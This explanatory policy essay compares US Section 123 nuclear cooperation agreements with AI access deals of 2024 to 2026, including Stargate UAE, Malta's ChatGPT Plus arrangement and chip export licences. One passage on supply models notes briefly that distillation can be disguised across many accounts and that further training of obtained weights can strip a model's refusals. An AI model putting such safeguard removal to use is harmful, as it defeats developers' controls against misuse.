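# Corporate AI access deals compared with US Section 123 nuclear cooperation agreements

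## Background: nuclear cooperation agreements and the ways AI is supplied

A Section 123 agreement sets the terms on which the United States trades civil nuclear technology with another country. It is named after Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which bars exports of American reactors, major reactor components and reactor fuel to a country until such an agreement is in force. In return for access to the technology, the recipient promises to keep it out of weapons, accepts safeguards (accounting, monitoring and inspection) and gives the United States a say over certain later uses.

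AI access deals are much newer than nuclear cooperation agreements. Since 2024, American companies, often with their government's backing, have offered foreign states AI models, chips and data centres. Nuclear and AI suppliers both want sales and influence, but they know their goods have dangerous uses. To prevent misuse once the goods are abroad, they must rely on promises, inspections or the buyer's continued need for what they supply.

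### From Atoms for Peace to the 1978 Act

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept American nuclear technology from other countries, but the Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain did in 1952. In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December, President Eisenhower (1953) proposed international cooperation on peaceful nuclear energy. According to the University of Vienna's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Speech, 1953*, he described both the danger of nuclear war and the benefits of nuclear energy in medicine, agriculture and power generation, and called for an international atomic energy agency under the United Nations. Under the proposal, as summarized in the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Age Timeline* (1993), all nuclear nations would turn over weapons-grade uranium and other materials to this agency, which could then share them with other countries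 for peaceful use.

The programme that followed ran mostly between pairs of governments. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which Eisenhower signed on 30 August, let private industry into the field and allowed cooperation with foreign countries once an agreement under Section 123 was in place. The section's original requirements were fairly light: an agreement had to state the terms, duration and scope of the cooperation, and the recipient had to guarantee that it would maintain the agreed safeguards and not put what it received to military use or pass it to unauthorised persons or beyond its own control. *International Agreements for Cooperation*, a mid-1960s hearing record of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, describes how each proposed agreement lay for 30 days before that committee, whose members came from both houses of Congress.

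The first agreements date from 1955 and were modest. According to a White House release reproduced by The American Presidency Project, Turkey's agreement provided for the Atomic Energy Commission to lease it up to 6 kilograms of uranium-235, from the 100 kilograms that the President had set aside for research reactors and other research abroad. Israel's agreement took effect the day it was signed, 12 July 1955, and *A List of Bilateral Civilian Interstate Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (Keeley, 2024) records several amendments and extensions over the following decade. The United States also offered to pay half the cost of a research reactor, up to $350,000. The largest research reactors produce about 20 megawatts, compared with about 3,000 for an average commercial power reactor, and the United States wrote separate agreements for the two kinds.

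The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was not founded until 1957. Its lasting work has been inspection and technical help, and it never became the international bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower had proposed. A State Department paper written after the agency's 1958 General Conference acknowledged concern that the bilateral agreements undercut the agency, but replied that most of them predated it and had served the programme well. Over time the two systems became more closely linked. In the mid-1960s, for instance, an amendment to the Israeli agreement provided for talks to transfer responsibility for safeguards to the IAEA.

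The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) entered into force in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that handles nonproliferation, counted close to 190 parties by the early 2010s. India, Israel and Pakistan had not joined, and North Korea had left in 2003.

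India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. This exposed a weakness in the older agreements, whose promises of peaceful use left room to argue that some explosions were peaceful.

Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), a Congressional Research Service primer, explains that the Act required states without nuclear weapons to put all their peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards before they could conclude an agreement. It let Congress review export licences under both existing and future agreements. It also provided for a halt to exports if a country tested a nuclear device, violated its safeguards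 agreement or continued weapons-related work. Some of the stricter rules therefore applied to partners that had signed under easier terms, and a long dispute with India over reactor fuel followed.

### Why civil supply carries a weapons risk

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent, and a bomb typically needs about 90 percent. Enrichment raises the share step by step, nowadays in long chains of centrifuges. A plant that enriches uranium for fuel can also enrich it for weapons, using the same machines. Reaching 5 percent takes more than half of the work needed to reach 90. US law treats uranium enriched above 20 percent with special caution.

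The second route to a bomb uses plutonium, which forms in a reactor when some of the common uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. The plutonium is very hard to steal or use while it stays in the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste. Reprocessing dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium chemically, after which it can go into new reactor fuel or into a weapon. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance* says enrichment and reprocessing raise concern because the technology countries generally use for energy can also serve a weapons programme. It describes the product of reprocessing as weapons-grade plutonium, which is a little too strong. Plutonium from ordinary power-reactor fuel is usually of a lower grade, which makes a bomb harder to design but still possible.

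A power reactor is a fairly limited danger if it burns imported fuel and its owner does not reprocess the spent fuel, while an enrichment or reprocessing plant brings its owner much closer to a bomb. Some states have given up enrichment and reprocessing by agreement, most prominently the United Arab Emirates in 2009. Ordinary agreements do not require this and rely instead on American consent.

### The nine criteria

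The 1978 Act gave Section 123a its present list of requirements, which now stands in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. In plain words, an agreement with a country that has no recognised nuclear weapons must provide for the following:

1. Safeguards apply to all supplied nuclear material and equipment, and to the plutonium or enriched uranium used in or produced with them, for as long as the recipient holds them, even if the agreement itself has ended.
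2. IAEA safeguards cover all nuclear material in all the recipient's peaceful activities, including those that owe nothing to the United States, as a condition of continued supply.
3. The recipient uses nothing supplied, and nothing produced with it, for a nuclear explosive device, for research on one, or for any other military purpose.
4. The United States may demand the return of supplied goods, and of nuclear material produced with them, if the recipient detonates a nuclear device or terminates or abrogates its IAEA safeguards agreement.
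5. The recipient passes nothing to unauthorised persons or out of its own control without American consent.
6. The recipient keeps the nuclear material physically secure.
7. The recipient does not enrich or reprocess the material, or alter its more sensitive forms in other ways, without prior American approval.
8. The recipient stores separated plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium enriched above 20 percent only in facilities that the United States has approved in advance.
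9. Whatever the recipient makes or builds with sensitive nuclear technology from the United States falls under all the same conditions.

The third condition closes the gap that India had found, because it covers any nuclear explosive device, including a peaceful one. The second requires comprehensive safeguards, which extend to a laboratory that the recipient built with its own money or bought from Russia. The other eight conditions apply only to American goods and what is produced from them.

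A recipient can meet all nine requirements and still keep an enrichment plant, provided that it gets consent before enriching American material there. The requirements also do not include the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites. American negotiators have sometimes sought more than the law requires. The President can exempt an agreement from any of the nine requirements if holding to it would seriously harm American nonproliferation aims or otherwise jeopardise the common defence and security. Congress must vote to approve an exempted agreement, whereas an ordinary one can take effect after 90 days of review unless Congress enacts a resolution against it.

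### Agreements in force

The Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation* lists 26 agreements in force, with 50 countries, the IAEA and the authorities on Taiwan. Countries outnumber agreements because a single agreement with Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, covers 27 European states. The partners include US rivals China and Russia as well as allies. Kerr and Nikitin's table, compiled in September 2026, has the same 26 entries.

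The usual term is 30 years, which Kerr and Nikitin's table gives for 20 of the 26 agreements. Turkey's agreement has a term of 15 years, South Korea's 20, India's 40 and Indonesia's 50, while Taiwan's has no end date. Several agreements have continued past their first term. Japan's reached 30 years in 2018 and remains in force until one side ends it, while those with Morocco, Turkey and Euratom renew automatically every five years. Others have no such clause, so when they expire the two governments must negotiate again and go back to Congress. Official lists can give different expiry dates. The Department of Energy gives 2040 for the South Korean agreement, while Kerr and Nikitin give 2035, which fits the 20-year term.

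Agreements also lapse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Cooperation Agreements and Nonproliferation* (2015) lists Israel, Venezuela, pre-revolutionary Iran and Vietnam among the former beneficiaries, though Vietnam has since concluded a new agreement. It contrasts these cases with a claim by Daniel Poneman, then Deputy Secretary of Energy, that more 123 agreements mean stronger controls on nuclear trade everywhere. The Iranian case complicates his claim, because the technology and training a country receives can outlast the government that made the promises.

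In 2025 the Department of Energy nevertheless announced a goal of at least 20 new agreements by the end of the 120th Congress in January 2029, so that American companies could enter new markets. An agreement with Saudi Arabia was before Congress in early December 2026. WPXI's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote* reported that it would take effect after 14 December unless both houses voted to stop it, and that the President could veto such a vote.

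### The three layers of nuclear trade

The agreement between governments is the first of three layers. It sets conditions but no price, and usually does not cover a particular sale. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Cooperation Agreements*, a statement of the American industry's position, stresses that these are not trade deals that lower tariffs or open markets. American firms need an agreement to export nuclear goods to a country, but American buyers may import them from a country that has none.

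After the framework agreement is in place, every export of nuclear material, equipment or technology still needs a specific licence or other authorisation, according to Kerr and Nikitin. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the independent agency that also regulates American nuclear power stations, licenses exports of reactors and fuel. The licensing criteria repeat many of the promises in the framework agreement: safeguards on the goods, no explosive use, physical security, and no retransfer or reprocessing without consent. The executive branch must also judge that the export will not be "inimical to the common defense and security". If the Commission finds that an export fails the criteria, the President can still authorise it by executive order, subject to a further period of congressional review.

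A framework agreement signed in one decade governs shipments in the next, when the recipient may have a different government and different plans. Because a reactor periodically needs fresh fuel, the supplier can reassess the recipient before each new shipment. A recipient that depends on American fuel has to remain acceptable to the United States for as long as the reactor runs, unless it finds another seller.

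Some goods and services can be exported under less demanding procedures. The Commission may license certain components without a Section 123 agreement if the recipient accepts IAEA safeguards on them and promises not to use them for explosives or retransfer them without consent. Reactor designs, operating information and training mostly fall under Part 810, a regulation under which the Secretary of Energy authorises transfers with the State Department's agreement. The Commerce Department handles exports of goods with both nuclear and other uses. A Section 123 agreement is therefore strictly necessary for reactors, fuel and the most closely held data, but much unclassified know-how can be exported without one. An agreement still helps, because the list of countries to which firms may send such know-how under a general authorisation is based largely on the list of Section 123 partners.

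The third layer is the vendor's contract, which sets the equipment, the price, the schedule and who bears the risk of delay. The Straits Times' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* reports that the Saudi agreement foresees AP1000 reactors worth tens of billions of dollars. The business would go to Westinghouse, which designed the AP1000 and now belongs to two Canadian-based companies, Cameco and Brookfield. Westinghouse can negotiate its fee but cannot release Saudi Arabia from the promises it makes to the United States in the framework agreement.

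Kerr and Nikitin note that the agreements authorise cooperation but do not guarantee it. Several of the small agreements of the 1950s never led to a reactor. The first US–China agreement produced no licensed trade for about 12 years after its approval. Ronald Reagan submitted it in 1985, and Congress approved it on condition that no licences be issued until the President had certified China's peaceful intentions and reported on its nonproliferation policies. Congress suspended nuclear cooperation altogether after the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989. Bill Clinton signed the certifications in January 1998, and the last review period ended that March.

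A deal can also depend on conditions that are not in the agreement's text. Donald Trump has insisted that the Saudi agreement will not become final unless Saudi Arabia normalises relations with Israel, according to WPXI, although The Straits Times reports that the agreement does not address the matter. A Section 123 agreement removes a legal obstacle, but the government that obtains one may still wait years for the supplier's political consent or for a vendor with a workable offer.

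### The three ways of supplying AI

A present-day AI model is, for practical purposes, a set of weights, which are numbers fixed by training that turn a question into an answer. A model may have hundreds of billions of them or more. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, takes a very large number of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Using the finished model takes far fewer chips, though serving a whole country still takes a great many. A state that wants AI from abroad can rent the use of a model, buy the chips, or obtain the weights. These options leave the supplier with very different degrees of control, and suppliers often combine them in one deal.

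With **hosted access**, the model runs on the provider's servers. A customer such as a ministry or hospital sends requests over a network and gets answers back, but never receives the model's weights. The closest equivalent in energy is exporting electricity while keeping the reactor at home.

The provider decides who may have an account, which version of the model they get and how much they may use it. It can filter requests and answers, keep records of both within the limits of its contract, and withdraw the service within minutes. No reactor supplier has had comparable control, because a reactor with fuel in its core can keep running without the seller's approval.

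The provider gives up control of the output. Software written by the model keeps working after the account closes, and the customer keeps whatever it has learned from the answers. A customer can also collect answers in bulk and use them to train another model, which is called distillation. The resulting copy is usually weaker than the original, but the provider cannot shut it off. Providers commonly forbid distillation in their terms of service and watch for usage patterns that reveal it, though a patient customer with many accounts may be able to disguise them.

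Hosting strengthens the provider's position at the recipient's expense. A government whose tax office relies on a hosted model depends every day on a foreign company and on the foreign state that can give that company orders. It may also have to trust the company with the questions it sends to the model. These worries explain much of the demand for the other two forms of supply.

**Chips in the recipient's territory.** The specialised processors that train and run large models are physical goods. They have serial numbers and cross borders, and tens of thousands of them need a large building and power supply. In this respect, they are the part of the AI trade most like nuclear equipment. Governments can license their export and, in principle, count them afterwards. In the United States, the Commerce Department handles this licensing, as it does for dual-use nuclear goods.

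A chip can be put to more varied uses than a reactor. It can run an American model, a Chinese one or one the recipient has trained itself, for medicine or for weapons design, and these uses look much alike from the outside. A supplier that sells the hardware outright does not see the computations. The owner can keep using the chips without the supplier's permission, and can rent them over a network to a customer in a third country without moving them. The supplier's remaining leverage comes mostly from future repairs, software updates and, above all, the next generation of chips, which the recipient will want within a few years if it means to keep up. This leverage is weaker than that created by a reactor's need for fuel, because old chips keep working even as newer ones outperform them.

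Two deals for the same number of chips in the same country can leave the American supplier with quite different amounts of control, depending on who owns the chips and runs the data centre. An American cloud company that owns and operates a data centre abroad can control who enters, which customers it serves and what it installs, much as it does at home. However, the host government can seize the site, and local law applies to the staff. If a local company owns the chips, the American supplier has only the control that the contract and the export licence provide.

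The weights of even a very large model fit on a few storage drives. Anyone with a copy can run it on suitable chips without connecting to the developer, and can make more copies at almost no cost. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Others may license a copy privately to a government or company under a contract that limits what the licensee may do with it.

Of the three forms of supply, transferring the model's weights leaves the developer with the least control. The developer cannot see how the recipient uses the model, and it cannot reliably recall the model, because the return or deletion of one copy does not prove that no others exist. A recipient with modest technical skill can train the model further on its own data and for its own purposes, and that training can remove the refusals the developer built in. Unlike reactor fuel, weights do not wear out with use,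 though they do fall behind newer models. The developer can withhold those newer models. It can also sue for breach of contract, if it learns of the breach and a court will hear the case against a foreign state.

In one intermediate arrangement, a developer can place its weights in a data centre on the recipient's soil but keep them encrypted, on hardware designed to release them only to approved software, so that the recipient can use the model but not copy it. The developer has most of a host's powers, including the power to cut off service, as long as it holds the keys and the hardware resists tampering by whoever physically holds the machines.

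## The AI deals of 2024–2026 and who is bound by them

No American statute specifies what an AI access deal must contain, so the parties to the deals of 2024–2026 chose the legal form themselves. Some deals are understandings between governments. Others are statements of intent between a government and a company, or commercial contracts. In a few "national" partnerships, the main local partner is a company rather than the state. The announcements tend to obscure these differences. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses "partnership" both for a data centre in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of one gigawatt and for a year's subscription for people in Malta who finish a two-hour course.

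### Frameworks between governments

On 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership and a data-centre campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. (Builders measure data centres by the electrical power they can draw, which limits how many chips they can run.) According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, would build the campus and operate it with several American companies. The largest American cloud companies and other approved providers would receive the computing capacity and could serve customers within about 3,200 kilometres, an area that holds nearly half the world's population.

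The department's release does not include the number of chips, but ETCentric's *OpenAI-Led Stargate UAE Is Latest in Middle East Tech Push* cites a Wall Street Journal report of up to 500,000 a year. It gives the framework's title as the Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation. In return, the Emirates pledged to prevent the diversion of the technology and to help check who rents the computing power. They also promised to match every dollar they put into the Abu Dhabi project with a dollar for AI infrastructure in the United States, according to Axios's *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025).

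It is unclear how firmly any of this binds either government. The official release summarises the pledges but does not include the text or give their legal status. Later that month, Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told The Cipher Brief that it was a government-to-government agreement with some security pledges whose specifics were still vague. A Section 123 agreement could not stay this vague, because the President has to send Congress the text.

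Saudi Arabia's framework followed on 18 November 2025, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington. The White House described the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership as a memorandum of understanding that would give the kingdom access to leading American systems while protecting American technology from foreign influence. During the same visit, the two governments declared that they had finished negotiating a Section 123 agreement. The nuclear agreement still had to be signed and then go through congressional review, while the AI memorandum needed no vote or waiting period. On 19 November, the Commerce Department announced that it had authorised exports of advanced chips to G42 and to Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company.

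In the Saudi case the commercial deals also came before the framework. Adamson told The Cipher Brief in May 2025 that American companies had just announced major deals with Humain, including the shipment of tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. She named Google, Amazon's cloud business, and the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia. The two governments signed their memorandum six months later. A reactor vendor can negotiate with a customer before a Section 123 agreement, but it cannot ship the reactor until one exists. The American chip companies needed export licences to deliver, but no law made them wait for a framework between the two governments.

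The United States has used a lighter form of agreement with close allies. It signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with Britain on 18 September 2025 and similar deals with Japan and South Korea at the end of October. These are published memoranda, not legally binding, on research, standards and industrial cooperation in AI and other fields. They do not commit anyone to deliver a stated number of chips or to pay for them. In December 2025 the United States suspended work under the British deal because of trade disputes over matters such as digital taxes and food standards.

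The British memorandum covers civil nuclear energy as well as AI. In the nuclear part, the two countries promise faster licensing of reactors, but a separate, binding Section 123 agreement, in force since the end of 2020, governs nuclear trade between them. No such agreement covers AI. If the memorandum lapsed, the Section 123 agreement would still set the conditions for British and American firms to trade reactor fuel, while their trade in AI chips and models would depend on whatever export rules the administration then in office applied.

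The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order on 23 July 2025, has no foreign party. The order directs the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete export packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security measures and applications. Each group names the countries it hopes to sell to and must comply with American export controls. The government then helps the chosen groups with diplomacy and access to federal loans and guarantees. Because the order applies only to American agencies, a foreign state that buys a package makes its promises in a contract or in a framework like the Emirati one.

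### OpenAI for Countries and the company memoranda

OpenAI (2025) announced its OpenAI for Countries initiative on 7 May 2025, about a week before the Abu Dhabi ceremony. The company offered to help states build data centres on their own soil, to provide a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and needs, and to set up a start-up fund with local and OpenAI capital. The partner countries would in turn invest in Stargate, the data-centre programme that OpenAI had begun in the United States with Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI aimed for ten projects in the first phase.

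The US government was involved in the initiative from the beginning. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, presented it as a way to spread "democratic AI" in competition with China. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* reported that OpenAI would work closely with the government, which controls exports, to determine where its technology could go.

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) describes the 11 country partnerships that existed by January 2026. Six involve new computing capacity: those in Argentina, Australia, Britain, Norway, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. In Germany, OpenAI is to supply models to government agencies through a cloud service run by the software company SAP. The other four concern schools, training and start-ups. Estonia has put an educational version of ChatGPT into every secondary school, and Ireland's programme helps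 small businesses use AI.

These partnerships also differ in who OpenAI's partners are. In Australia the partner is NEXTDC, a data-centre company that plans an A$7 billion campus in Sydney. In South Korea the new capacity comes with Samsung and SK, and in Italy the named partner for start-ups is a venture capital fund. OpenAI writes of collaborations with "governments and companies". A contract between OpenAI and NEXTDC may be very important for Australia's supply of AI, but it does not oblige the Commonwealth of Australia to do anything, because a state cannot take on a duty under an agreement it has not joined.

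Some governments have signed agreements directly with AI companies, usually memoranda. Britain signed one with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July. Both are short, public and expressly voluntary. The parties agree to explore uses of AI in public services and share technical information, but leave any purchases to normal procurement. Anthropic's memorandum with Rwanda, signed in February 2026, is closer to a supply agreement because it includes access to Claude and training for government developers.

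Nuclear diplomacy has an equivalent for these memoranda. Since about 2019, the State Department has signed nuclear cooperation memoranda of understanding with countries that may later want American reactors. The nuclear memoranda set up regular contacts between officials and experts, but they do not bind either side or permit any exports.

### Malta: a year's subscription

Malta's arrangement with OpenAI is a simple case of hosted access. On 16 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced what it described as the world's first partnership to bring ChatGPT Plus, its paid consumer service, to all citizens of a country. The Government of Malta's *Malta first in the world* (2026) describes a slightly narrower offer. Citizens and residents aged 14 and over who complete a free online course of about two hours receive a free one-year subscription to either ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal with its Copilot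 assistant. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority developed the course with the University of Malta.

The initiative came from Malta. The government announced it in October 2025 with the 2026 budget. Ian Borg, the deputy prime minister, then held meetings in Silicon Valley, and Maltese diplomats put the Authority in touch with OpenAI. Neither Malta nor OpenAI mentions any role for the US government.

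Take-up has been considerable for a country of fewer than 600,000 people. The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for 'AI għal Kulħadd' programme* (2026) reports that in the first seven weeks more than 29,000 people started the course, and 15,839 completed it and received a subscription. By early November about 50,000 had applied and 32,000 had finished.

The November figures come from a parliamentary answer in which Silvio Schembri, the economy minister, refused to publish the agreement with OpenAI. Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma' OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva* reports that Schembri considered its contents confidential and commercially sensitive. He offered to let Darren Carabott, the opposition member who had asked for the agreement, read it in confidence. His answer did not give the agreement's value or the parties' obligations.

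heise online's *Malta's residents can use OpenAI or Microsoft AI for free* gives the normal price of ChatGPT Plus as 23 euros a month. At that price, 32,000 yearly subscriptions would cost about 8.8 million euros, which is a rough ceiling on the deal's value. The true figure is probably lower, because some people chose Microsoft's product and a government buying in bulk can expect a discount. OpenAI may also bear part of the cost to win customers.

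The only published conditions apply to individual users. According to MDIA's programme page, *AI for All (AI għal Kulħadd)*, each licence is personal and revocable and runs for 12 months from activation. The holder may not sell it, give it away or share the account details. MDIA does not have to renew the licence or pay for a second year. These are ordinary terms for a software subscription. If the Maltese state has promised OpenAI anything beyond payment and administration, the promise is in the unpublished agreement.

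The agreement was not needed to make ChatGPT Plus available in Malta, where anyone with a bank card could already buy it. The deal changed the price and added a course.

### Stargate UAE: infrastructure on foreign soil

Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster within the 5-gigawatt campus, has more elaborate legal arrangements. OpenAI and its partners announced it on 22 May 2025, a week after the two governments announced their framework. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI describes it as the first partnership under OpenAI for Countries and names G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as the other participants. According to EnterpriseAM, G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it.

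G42 also pays for the buildings. OODAloop's *OpenAI Commits to Giant U.A.E. Data Center in Global Expansion*, which summarises a press report, adds that only the first 200 megawatts had a completion date, the end of 2026, and that the partners had not finalised the rest. It describes G42 as controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Emirates' national-security adviser and the president's brother. He also chairs the council that oversees AI policy in Abu Dhabi. A promise by G42 therefore has much of the state's authority behind it in practice, but G42 is legally a company and its signature does not bind the Emirates.

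The announcement also covered ChatGPT access for the population, but accounts of the offer differ. Axios reported that the Emirates would secure ChatGPT Plus subscriptions for everyone, while EnterpriseAM wrote only of "nationwide ChatGPT access", which could mean much less. A year later, OpenAI claimed that Malta was the first country with a partnership to give all its citizens ChatGPT Plus, which suggests that the Emirati offer had not taken that form.

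War has since complicated the project. In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, and damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates. In April the Iranian armed forces named Stargate as a target in a video that showed its position beside Al Dhafra Air Base, where American aircraft are stationed. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relays a September Reuters report that planners were replacing the single campus with smaller sites across the country, some of them underground and with air defences. Reuters relied on six unnamed people and could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan or what it would cost.

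Construction has continued all the same. In October 2026 an executive of a state-owned AI company told El Colombiano that work on the site had never stopped, and the newspaper described the first 200 megawatts as almost finished (*¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?*). The full campus is much further from completion. It could consume power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

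The contracts for Stargate UAE presumably specify who will pay for the concrete, the air defences and any delay, but the partners have not published them.

Companies can also sign new commercial deals without reopening the governments' framework, as nuclear vendors can under a Section 123 agreement. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI, G42 and ADNOC, the state oil company, announced a multi-year partnership to use OpenAI's models in planning oil production and sales, as UA.News reported in *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

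### Where each form would sit in the nuclear trade

The AI arrangements match the three layers of the nuclear trade (framework agreement, export licence and vendor's contract) unevenly.

| Arrangement | Public text | Legal force | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–UAE framework, May 2025 | Official summary | Not given in the summary | Section 123 agreement, without contents fixed by statute |
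| US–Saudi memorandum, November 2025 | Official summary | Memorandum of understanding, a form that is usually non-binding | Section 123 agreement, without contents fixed by statute |
| Technology Prosperity Deals, autumn 2025 | Full text | Non-binding | Nuclear cooperation memorandum |
| American AI Exports Program, July 2025 | Full text of the order | Directs US agencies only | Export promotion and finance |
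| Commerce Department chip licences | Usually confidential | Binding on the exporter | Nuclear export licence |
| British memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | Full text | Non-binding | Nuclear cooperation memorandum |
| Stargate UAE, May 2025 | Announcements | Commercial contracts | Vendor's contract |
| Malta and OpenAI, May 2026 | Withheld | Signed agreement with undisclosed obligations | Vendor's contract |

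Governments have published the non-binding memoranda on AI, while the enforceable licences and contracts remain mostly confidential. In nuclear trade, the most important promises are both binding and public. Members of Congress, journalists and neighbouring states can look up what South Korea or the United Arab Emirates promised the United States about reprocessing.

The chip export licences also bind the recipient less directly than nuclear licences do. A Commerce Department licence binds the company that exports the chips, which must pass on any condition about who may use them to the buyer by contract. A nuclear export licence also binds the exporter, but the recipient's government has already made the corresponding promise to the United States in the Section 123 agreement. In the AI trade, such a government promise exists only where there is a government framework, and it is only as firm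 as the framework's wording.

### Is a company's deal a private Section 123 agreement?

OpenAI's negotiations with a state over access to a powerful technology would be comparable to the US government's nuclear negotiations in 1955 only if four conditions held. The company would have to exchange access for restraint, as the United States does, and have the authority to set the terms. Those terms would have to bind the recipient state, and the deal would have to be the only way for that state to get the technology.

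**Access for restraint.** OpenAI publicly asks partner countries mainly for investment. Its May 2025 announcement does include the principle that governments should not use AI to amass control, and Lehane told Axios that the company wanted to protect individual freedoms. But the first partner was the Emirates, which Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security described to The Cipher Brief as non-democratic. She did not think democracy could be a precondition for such deals, since the governments concerned would never agree to it, and preferred to look at where interests align. OpenAI evidently did not use its principle to screen partners, though it may appear in the contracts as a limit on use. The publicly visible restraint in the Emirati case, the pledge against diversion, is a promise from one government to another.

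**Authority over the terms.** The comparison has more substance here, because the host of a model keeps far more control than the seller of a reactor. Limits on use in the nuclear trade come from the agreement between governments, while many of the limits in hosted AI come from the supplier's own terms of service. But a company can relax those terms whenever it likes, including to please a large customer. American nuclear negotiators cannot relax the nine statutory conditions as freely. OpenAI also cannot decide alone where its infrastructure goes, since the US government can refuse a licence for the chips.

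A state that signs a commercial contract can be bound by it as a buyer, and courts in many countries will hear claims against it. Malta may well have accepted such duties, but they would concern only a purchase. A Section 123 recipient makes promises about its conduct as a state, some of which cover nuclear activities unconnected to the United States. Stargate UAE binds the state even less than a purchase contract would, because the Emirati participant is G42. If G42 broke its contract, OpenAI could pursue G42, but it could not claim under the contract that the Emirates had broken an international commitment. Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024 comes closest to a Section 123 agreement in this respect, because the two companies also made a binding agreement that gave security assurances to both governments.

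AI has no general equivalent of the legal bar that makes a Section 123 agreement important. Maltese residents could subscribe to ChatGPT before May 2026 and can still do so after their free year. Humain made its deals with American chip companies before a Saudi framework existed. Chips for the Gulf do need export licences, but the Commerce Department can grant or refuse them whether or not a framework exists.

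The company's deal is therefore most like the vendor's contract, but no statute sets its conditions of supply. This is a serious objection to the comparison, because much of the strength of a Section 123 agreement comes from such a statute.

A defender of the comparison can reply that a company's deal is only part of the arrangement. The Emirates' contracts with American companies are subject to a government framework and the chips need export licences, so there are government controls above the contracts, though under different names than in nuclear trade. This is largely right for Stargate UAE. The companies announced the project a week after the governments announced the framework, and OpenAI developed it in close coordination with the US government. Adamson estimated that American cloud companies, which American regulators can reach directly, would operate about 80 percent of the computing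 capacity going to the Emirates.

But the reply shifts the comparison from the company to the government. The closest thing to a Section 123 agreement in the Emirati case is the framework of 15 May 2025 together with the licences, and these are much easier to change than a Section 123 agreement. American export-control law lets the executive require licences and decide what conditions to attach to them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion framework, a worldwide set of rules for AI chips. The Trump administration revoked it in May, in the same week as the Abu Dhabi announcement. A group of Democratic senators called the Gulf deals a "breathtaking rollback" of export controls, but they could only write to the Secretaries of Commerce and State and ask for more scrutiny.

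The reply does not work for Malta, because nobody has identified a government framework or special licence governing its agreement with OpenAI. That absence is easy to defend, since hosted access gives Malta neither chips nor model weights.

In Abu Dhabi the hardware is on the recipient's soil, and American influence depends more on the chips that have not yet arrived. Only the first 200 of Stargate UAE's 1,000 megawatts are near completion in late 2026, so most of the chips the cluster will need still require American export approval. Until all of them have been delivered, each new shipment gives the Commerce Department a chance to ask for better terms, much as a reactor's need for fresh fuel gives its supplier one.

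## What the recipient promises to forgo

A state that receives nuclear technology can make three promises, each broader than the last. It can promise not to misuse what it receives, never to build a nuclear weapon by any means, or not to acquire enrichment or reprocessing plants even for civilian fuel.

Section 123 requires the recipient to promise not to misuse what it receives. Its conditions on use, enrichment and reprocessing apply to American goods and the material made with them, but not to uranium that the recipient mines itself and enriches in a plant of its own design.

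The recipient's promise never to build a nuclear weapon comes from the NPT. Section 123 does not repeat that promise, but supports it by requiring comprehensive safeguards and a US right to demand the return of what it supplied, even if the recipient builds a weapon without American help.

The NPT allows enrichment under safeguards, so a state can keep both promises and still own an enrichment plant. Under the gold standard, the state also promises not to have one. Kerr and Nikitin trace the phrase to State Department spokesman P. J. Crowley, who used it in August 2010 to describe the agreement with the United Arab Emirates. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), members of Congress who use the phrase often mean the Additional Protocol as well, although American negotiators were asking partners for the Protocol before the gold standard existed.

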